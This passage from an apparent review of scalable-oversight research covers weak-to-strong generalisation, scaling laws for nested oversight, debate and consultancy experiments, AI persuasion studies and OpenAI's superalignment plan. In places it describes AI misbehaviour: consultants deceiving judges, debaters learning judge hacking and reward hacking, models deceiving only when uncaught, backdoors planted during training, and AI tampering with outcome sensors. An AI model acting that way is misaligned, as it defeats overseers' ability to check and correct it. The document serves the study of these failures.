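Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the reward for confidence. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student did much better than its labels. The pattern of the mistakes can therefore matter as much as their number.

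Their models had another advantage that superhuman ones may lack. The internet contains many examples of people answering questions like those in the experiment, so the large models' training data probably included examples of the required skill, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a model to learn from.

Later theoretical work supports part of this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model and the training objective are the main limits on the student. The weak model has to be accurate, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on the weak model's labels for too long. For one kind of task, and under certain assumptions, the student improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree.

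Burns and colleagues' criticism of human studies is fair for MMLU, where the model had no clear advantage over one person. But their own design doesn't let the overseer ask questions, check quotations or use an assistant, which are the abilities that debate and amplification try to improve. Sandwiching tests whether people can get better labels from a model they don't fully trust, while weak-to-strong generalisation tests how well a model can learn from bad labels. Burns and colleagues consider the two complementary, and suggest checking their own results by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

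### Scaling laws for oversight

Both kinds of experiment give results for particular pairs of overseer and model. Researchers would also like to know what happens as the gap between them grows. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between two players of unequal ability and gives each an Elo score, as in chess. If the overseer's score is *D* points higher than its opponent's, the standard Elo formula gives its chance of winning as

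$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%.

Each player's score stays flat while its general capability is too low for the task, rises in a straight line as that capability improves, and levels off once the player has mastered the task. The study first checks this pattern on a version of Nim, a simple game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. It then fits curves for four oversight games called Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

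It also analyses nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. The aim is to find the number of levels that makes success most likely. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling have a similar structure.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of steps can be neither one nor very large. Suppose a model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, but the rules of the game give every overseer a 400-point head start. Developers can close the gap in one step or divide it into equal steps.

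| Levels | Overseer's lead at each level | Chance that one level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each level safer but add more levels that can fail. With these numbers, two levels are best, and the process still fails 42% of the time. This assumes that levels fail independently and that one failure ruins the result.

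Such curves could warn developers that an oversight method is about to stop working. But researchers can only fit them to games where they know who won. Applying them to stronger models assumes that the relationship stays the same, which experiments with weaker models can't confirm.

### When experts can no longer check everything

Sandwiching requires someone who knows the right answer, and in mathematics such people are getting harder to find. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them on questions that mathematicians had not been able to answer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and fall into 372 groups of related results.

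The release shows what checking such work involves, though it was not an oversight experiment. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

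The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one had been formally verified.

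Even where experts could check each manuscript, checking all 722 at one a week would take one person about 14 years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Experts could check a random sample instead. If they examined 50 manuscripts and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the manuscripts were wrong. Out of 722 manuscripts, around 40 could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. Sampling can show how reliable a system is on average, but only if the experts can judge every manuscript they draw.

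### A computer as the final check

Lean can take over part of the experts' role because it can check a proof however clever the proof is. Researchers could therefore run a new kind of sandwiching experiment, in which mathematicians, helped by AI assistants or debaters, judge written proofs without seeing Lean's results. The researchers would then compare the mathematicians' verdicts with Lean's. They would also need faulty proofs, perhaps from the model's failed attempts or with planted errors, as in OpenAI's training of CriticGPT, because judges could otherwise score perfectly by accepting everything.

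People still have to confirm that a formal check has proved the claim they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof, so the computer had not checked the written argument. Hansen thought the code probably contained a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

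When a proof has no formal version, experts have to start from the text. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The physicists have the expertise that sandwiching requires, but no known correct answer to check the proof against.

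Most of the work that scalable oversight is meant for, such as comparing transit plans or giving medical advice, has no equivalent of Lean.

### Testing beyond the best experts

Cotra had considered what to do once a model surpassed everyone at a fuzzy task, using the example of choosing shares. She suggested three tests:

- Give both experts and ordinary people the best available assistance, and have each group train a model. If the assistance works, it should matter little who receives it, so the two models should behave alike.
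- Wait until the results are known. Researchers could compare a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on how share prices actually moved over the following year.
- Develop tools for reading a model's inner workings, and try them first on a system such as AlphaGo Zero. If professional players could use the tools to learn something new about Go, financial analysts might later use them to examine a share-picking model.

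The first test can reveal a failure but can't prove success, because both groups might make the same mistake. If the same assistant misled both experts and ordinary people, the two models would agree but both be wrong.

Waiting for the outcome gives an independent answer, but it is slow and works only if the outcome is visible. Cotra was wary of relying on outcomes for very capable systems, since such systems might interfere with the cameras and sensors used to measure the outcomes. She preferred to use hindsight as a check during research.

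Her main hope was that researchers could do most of the work before models overtook the experts. If a method worked in many fields, and for overseers at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for it to fail when models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.

Testing oversight before models surpass experts is reasonable for mistakes that grow gradually with task difficulty. It is less convincing for deception, because a model might start to deceive people only once it could do so without getting caught. Researchers can partly prepare for this by testing oversight on models they have trained to mislead, while experts can still tell when those models succeed.

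## Testing debate with human and AI judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing debate with people in every role, because language models could not yet debate in ordinary language. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is an honest one.

Irving and Askell expected the effect of debate to depend on the judge. Some people are biased but change their minds when someone points out the bias, and debate would make their verdicts fairer. Others accept anything that supports what they already think, so debaters would learn to appeal to those beliefs. Irving and Askell guessed that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it, but they called this only an intuition and warned that the threshold might differ between questions. They hoped to find or train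 "superjudges", much as earlier research had found amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals.

A good test of debate is hard to design. The researchers need a question whose answer they know but the judge doesn't, with a plausible wrong answer. The debaters need to know more than the judge, who still has to be able to check some facts. The debate should be too short to contain a full proof of the answer, and the judge shouldn't be able to spot the liar from clues such as the extra time it takes to make up a lie. Questions about long stories meet most of these conditions, so several teams used QuALITY, the reading test from Anthropic's sandwiching experiment.

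### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each using up to 500 characters plus one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who could open the whole story for only 90 seconds.

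On about half of the questions, those with the most tempting wrong answers, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, those who also saw the quotations 73.3%, and those who saw the story, quotations and arguments 71.7%. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

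The writers had worked separately and had not answered each other's points, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). It also chose 16 judges who had done well in a trial and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges with the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining if they were unsure, the arguments still made no difference.

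In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves. This limited what a debater could add, because a judge who doubted a claim could look for the passage without waiting for an opponent to quote it.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In the next experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

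Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for one answer and the judge asked questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. They designed this as a worst case of RLHF, where a model learns to make its answers sound true to people who can't check them. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge received the same amount of text in both formats.

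Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

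In 46% of the debates that the judge decided wrongly, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. More skilled debaters should overlook useful evidence less often, but they might also be better at lying.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, they were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% if it defended the right one.

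The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Each judge gave a probability for each answer, and the score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct one, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings. Judges in those three settings usually picked the right answer, but they were so confident in some of their mistakes that their average score fell below −1.

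### Making the debaters more persuasive

Within a few months, better models had changed the result for AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the QuALITY stories from the judge. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of its argument at each turn, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

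The human judges were 21 people chosen from 30 after training. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

The researchers also varied the debaters' skill by using different models and generating different numbers of versions of each argument. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, whether its answer was right or wrong. More persuasive debaters led an AI judge to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led it to less accurate ones. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one.

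The debate proposal predicts this pattern, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues warn that debate might not work as well with deceptive models.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in the 2023 experiment. When the researchers discarded verdicts in which a human judge was less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Developers could therefore train only on the verdicts that judges are sure of.

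In this experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. Irving had expected judges to need to ask questions, because a misunderstanding had ruined one of his own debates.

### When the judge can see everything

A superhuman system's advantage over its overseers will usually be better reasoning or greater knowledge, rather than access to a document they aren't allowed to read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both kinds of advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models in place of human judges.

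Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters on nine tasks. In three, the judge could not see the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, and difficult science and image questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question was less favourable:

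- With a hidden article, debate helped all the judges except Gemma 7B. But every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could just read the article.
- With nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow the arguments. The researchers suspect that the models' training also favoured direct answers, since developers train models to answer questions much more often than to judge arguments.

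A second experiment let the AI system choose its side, as it normally would in training. As a consultant, Gemini chose the right answer 88% of the time when an article was hidden from the judge and 84% of the time on text tasks with nothing hidden. The judge was about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

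Suppose the model is right on 84 questions out of 100. A judge who accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, whether they are right or wrong, will reward about 14 wrong ones. If the judge instead accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones after a debate, the judge will reward about 10 wrong ones. Debate barely changes the judge's overall accuracy, from about 77 correct verdicts to 78, but training would reinforce about a third fewer of the model's mistakes.

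Two later studies were more favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped a weak model judge a stronger model's proposed answers. The weak model always received the problem and the answer, and in a debate it also received a critic's stance or argument. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) tested debate on questions with images, but only where two models disagreed. The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate with either than the individual models were.

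### Why the experiments disagree

The comparison explains much of the disagreement. Consultancy is an easy format to beat, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. The experiments on QuALITY look less impressive next to a judge who has read the story:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
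| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For the AI judge in the last row, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the source. Debate is useful when the source is too long to read, such as all the published research on a drug, but reading is better if the judge has time.

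Consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultant. But people would soon stop using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined the more realistic case of people judging the output of a system they know is usually right, and found it hard to help them judge more accurately.

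Genuine quotations matter at least as much as the debate format. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, since a liar could then invent a different story, and more accurate when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also benefited from quotations but not from arguments. In these experiments, much of debate's value came from two opponents choosing which evidence the judge should see, and the prose around the evidence sometimes helped the liar. Debate loses this advantage where there is no trusted source to quote, as in a forecast of how a new transit line would change a city.

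More rounds did not help much either. The second round made no difference to the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, and three rounds were no better than one in Kenton and colleagues'. In Khan and colleagues', GPT-3.5 became a worse judge after the second round. But the judges in these experiments read the whole transcript and decided which side was more convincing. The results therefore don't test the version of debate in the theorems, where the last disputed claim decides the winner.

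### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and Askell worried about judges with existing beliefs. Obscure science-fiction stories don't test this well, because judges are unlikely to have the strong feelings about their plots that people have about vaccines. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

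The researchers also gave AI judges the background and beliefs of particular participants. With debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But an AI model may already have learned the facts about COVID-19 in training, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better at judging arguments.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They designed the experiment so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, and therefore that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated that policy in three turns of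 up to 100 words each, and the judge answered again. The debaters knew more than the judge but had no hidden source.

| Human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but the gain in the third row could easily be due to chance.

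The first result is encouraging because the judges often corrected a false belief, which the QuALITY experiments couldn't test. But the judges chose between two options, so their accuracy of 57.6% was only 7.6 points better than guessing. That is a large improvement on where they started but would make a poor training signal. The debate group also began about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

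In most settings, debate helped AI judges much less than it helped human judges. The AI judges were all weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using larger panels of AI judges did not help. These results matter for training because a model would judge most of the debates.

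### Training models to debate

All the experiments so far told existing models to debate, whereas the debate proposal is about models that learn from winning and losing. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments only roughly imitates that learning.

Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves. As the debaters became stronger, the judge became more accurate. To separate the effect of training from the effect of seeing both sides, the researchers also tested "double consultancy", in which two models trained as lone consultants argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both. If each side has only one turn, this has the same format as a debate, since neither side can reply to the other.

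At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with models being trained to debate and models being trained as consultants. By halfway through, they were more accurate with the models trained to debate. The format was identical, so the difference must have come from what each kind of training rewarded. A consultant only has to sound convincing alone, whereas a debater loses if its opponent's case is better, so debate training favours claims that remain convincing when compared with an opponent's.

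Two studies from 2026 used debate to improve the answers themselves. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI judge. The models solved more problems but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a behaviour researchers call judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates each answer without hearing an opponent. Debate training led to less reward hacking, which Carro and colleagues call the first evidence of such an effect.

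These results are closer to the original proposal than any from 2022 to 2024, and they support its central idea that an opponent makes cheating harder. They also confirm Irving and Askell's warning that debaters will learn whatever works on the judge they have. One possible defence is to use several different judges, since a trick that fools one may fail on another. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, when one judge disagreed with the rest, judges who had been right gave in more often than those who had been wrong, even though they had been more confident. In panels of different models, judges who had been wrong gave in more often.

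### One persuader or two

The more persuasive AI systems are, the more protection an opponent needs to provide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters.

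The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising company at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

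These results count against relying on a lone AI adviser. In 2023 judges could usually tell when GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer about a story, but it would be unwise to assume they could do the same with current systems. Khan and colleagues had already found that judges do worse as such advisers become more persuasive. The new results also suggest that a human expert would be a weak opponent for an AI debater, at least if both could write as much and as fast as they liked.

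In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each persuader talked to someone without an opponent present, so the results don't show what happens when two equally persuasive systems oppose each other. The experiments also measured how much people's views changed, not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

Judges seem to be swayed by length. Khan and colleagues' AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, every ten extra words made people slightly more likely to choose an answer. Most of the debate experiments had a word limit, which would remove some of this advantage, but a strict limit also leaves the honest side less room to explain a mistake.

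Having an opponent protects the judge only if the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage that remains as both debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found such an advantage, and it grew with the debaters' skill. Kenton and colleagues also found one, but it did not clearly grow on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers a possible reason for the advantage. On subjective questions, models argued better for positions they already favoured than for positions assigned to them. This effect helps the honest side when the models' beliefs are true, but it will make the wrong answer more persuasive if both debaters share a false belief.

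## What AI laboratories took from the proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described using AI models to judge answers during training, which puts part of the 2018 proposals into practice. Their published work on debate, however, has mostly been research. Another idea, having AI systems do alignment research, began as a plan in 2022 and had become an experiment by 2026.

### OpenAI's plan of 2022

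OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), written by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, turned the earlier ideas into stages:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate work that they can't judge alone.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

Recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification belonged to the second stage, and recursive reward modelling was OpenAI's main direction. The company also placed its book-summary model in this stage, because the model's chapter summaries helped people judge a summary of the whole book. Another model browsed the web and supplied quotations so that people could check facts.

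The third stage of OpenAI's plan changed the purpose of the second. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had hoped to align agents in general. OpenAI now wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working indefinitely, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and help align its own successors.

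Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, accepted that recursive reward modelling would eventually stop working. It only had to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. He expected this to be easier than aligning a general-purpose agent, for several reasons:

- The system could be worse than people at most things, and it wouldn't need an internet connection or a lasting memory.
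- It wouldn't have to report every flaw it knew about, if people had another way to find them.
- It could be slow and expensive, because it wouldn't compete with commercial products.

All this assumes that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike's evidence included peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews are informative, but less so than the 77% suggests. Both committees could also accept a paper because the same mistaken argument persuaded them.

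OpenAI listed weaknesses of its plan. AI assistants could amplify subtle biases in the evaluation, and even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use before alignment is solved.

### Who checks the AI's research?

Someone still has to judge the research. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post in which Leike set out the idea, objected that training an AI system to produce proposals that reviewers like also trains it to produce proposals that fool them.

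Another commenter gave a numerical example. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising proposal chosen at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Someone replied that the same counting would discredit almost everything people write about alignment. The commenter answered that people can partly trust the thinking that led them to a proposal, whereas an AI system might invent a convincing line of thought that it had never followed.

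Leike replied that ordinary reward modelling would be enough if people could reject every bad proposal unaided, but he thought it unlikely that they could. He was more optimistic that, with AI assistants, people could judge proposals better than they could write them. Reviewers can reject some good proposals, because more computing will produce others, but they must not accept a bad one.

In his later post, Leike applied the same rule to obfuscated arguments. If a program relies on a number being prime and the model can offer no evidence that it is, an assistant can point out the gap and people can discard the program. Leike thought alignment research could tolerate losing some good work this way, but he conceded that deliberately deceptive work might be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model,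 and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible won't look for it.

The plan divided other researchers. According to their colleague Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with it but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) compared people who outsource alignment research to AI with a client who can't judge a hired expert's work, much as the commenter on Cotra's post had. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who don't understand a problem will train an AI system to repeat their confusions.

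The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the case for trying to automate alignment research anyway. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he argues that if alignment needs a lot of work quickly, people may be too slow and too few to do it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he takes some comfort in other fields having the same evaluation problems. These problems also slow down research that makes AI more capable, so companies will work hard to solve them. But the solutions might come too late, and mistakes in alignment might do more harm than mistakes in other fields.

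### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. It also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests would detect them.

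OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called this a real and meaningful commitment but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the approach was "pretty likely" to work.

OpenAI's work in this period included weak-to-strong generalisation and CriticGPT. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes a third project, which trained three models on school mathematics problems:

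- An honest prover tried to solve each problem and convince the verifier.
- A sneaky prover tried to convince the verifier of a wrong solution.
- A small verifier tried to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones.

Unlike debaters, the two provers never answered each other, and each kept the same role throughout. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge the honest prover's solutions. As training went on, people judged them faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct solutions, people became worse at judging its work. The honest prover, however, solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike thought the team should have let it work privately before writing a solution for others to read.

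Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. The team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years, so its closure is weak evidence of whether its approach would have worked. Leike joined Anthropic, where his team took up the same goal of aligning an automated alignment researcher.

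### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a model to be harmless without any human labels that identified harmful answers (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). People instead wrote a "constitution", a short list of principles such as choosing the answer that is less harmful or less unethical.

The first stage uses supervised learning:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
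2. The program draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. The program can repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
4. A fresh copy of the original language model learns to give the revised answers directly.

The second stage, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is reward modelling with AI judgements. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model estimates which answer better fits a given principle. If it gives the first answer a probability of 80%, the training labels are 0.8 and 0.2. Ordinary reward modelling then follows, using these labels and human judgements of helpfulness.

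Human raters found the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback alone. But with too much training, the models became preachy or added stock phrases of reassurance, a familiar kind of problem that arose because the reward model overrated such responses.

The first stage resembles iterated amplification, in that a model learns to produce in one call an answer that originally took several. But the model follows written rules instead of direction from a person or an imitation of one, and it doesn't split the question into smaller ones. The method mainly saves human labour on judgements that people could make themselves, such as what is wrong with advice on breaking into a neighbour's network. Its success is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people can't judge.

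The AI judgement goes straight into the reward model, whereas in recursive reward modelling a person makes the final judgement. If the judging model consistently misreads a principle, the final model will learn the misreading, and nobody will see the individual judgements that caused it.

### AI graders in released models

Companies' own documents show that they now use AI judgements to train the models they release. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes GPT-4-based classifiers that checked answers against written rules and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), the report released with the models, lists human feedback and Constitutional AI among the training methods. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes rewards from a model of human preferences and from a "critic", a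 model instructed to grade answers against written criteria.

None of these three documents describes training by debate, or a chain of assistants, each helping people judge the next. They support the narrower conclusion that companies trust AI models to apply rules people have written. OpenAI's code reviewer is closer to the 2018 idea, because programmers read its comments and decide what to do, but the automatic checks OpenAI uses in training run without one.

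Leike argued in his talk that better judging would also protect against deception, because companies use models as sources of reward, as in Constitutional AI, and as monitors after release. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a monitor as capable as the agent should catch the agent. This assumes that the monitor uses its full abilities and isn't itself deceptive.

### Debate at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

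Anthropic studied debate with New York University. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes early results from training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. Each debater wrote a single long argument, and another version of Claude 2 judged. Training raised the debaters' Elo score by about 100 points, enough to beat an untrained debater about 64% of the time, and the judge also became more accurate.

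The aim was a method that people could trust whenever it gave an answer, even if it often gave none. A judge should therefore stay at 50% confidence until one side has fully proved its case, even if that side has argued much better than the other. An audience member asked why the researchers hadn't copied peer review, where nobody has to defend a claim they don't believe. Bowman answered that developers can't assume a model believes the side it picks. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He also warned that the approach fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

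Amplified oversight is central to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sets the demanding standard that people with AI help should judge an output about as well as someone who understood all the system's reasons for producing it, including any the system would hide if it could. Debate is one way to approach this standard. The paper also proposes monitoring the system and restricting its access, as a second line of defence in case training fails to align it. The paper presents all this as a research plan, so it is evidence of what the company intends rather than of how it trains Gemini.

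### A safety case based on debate

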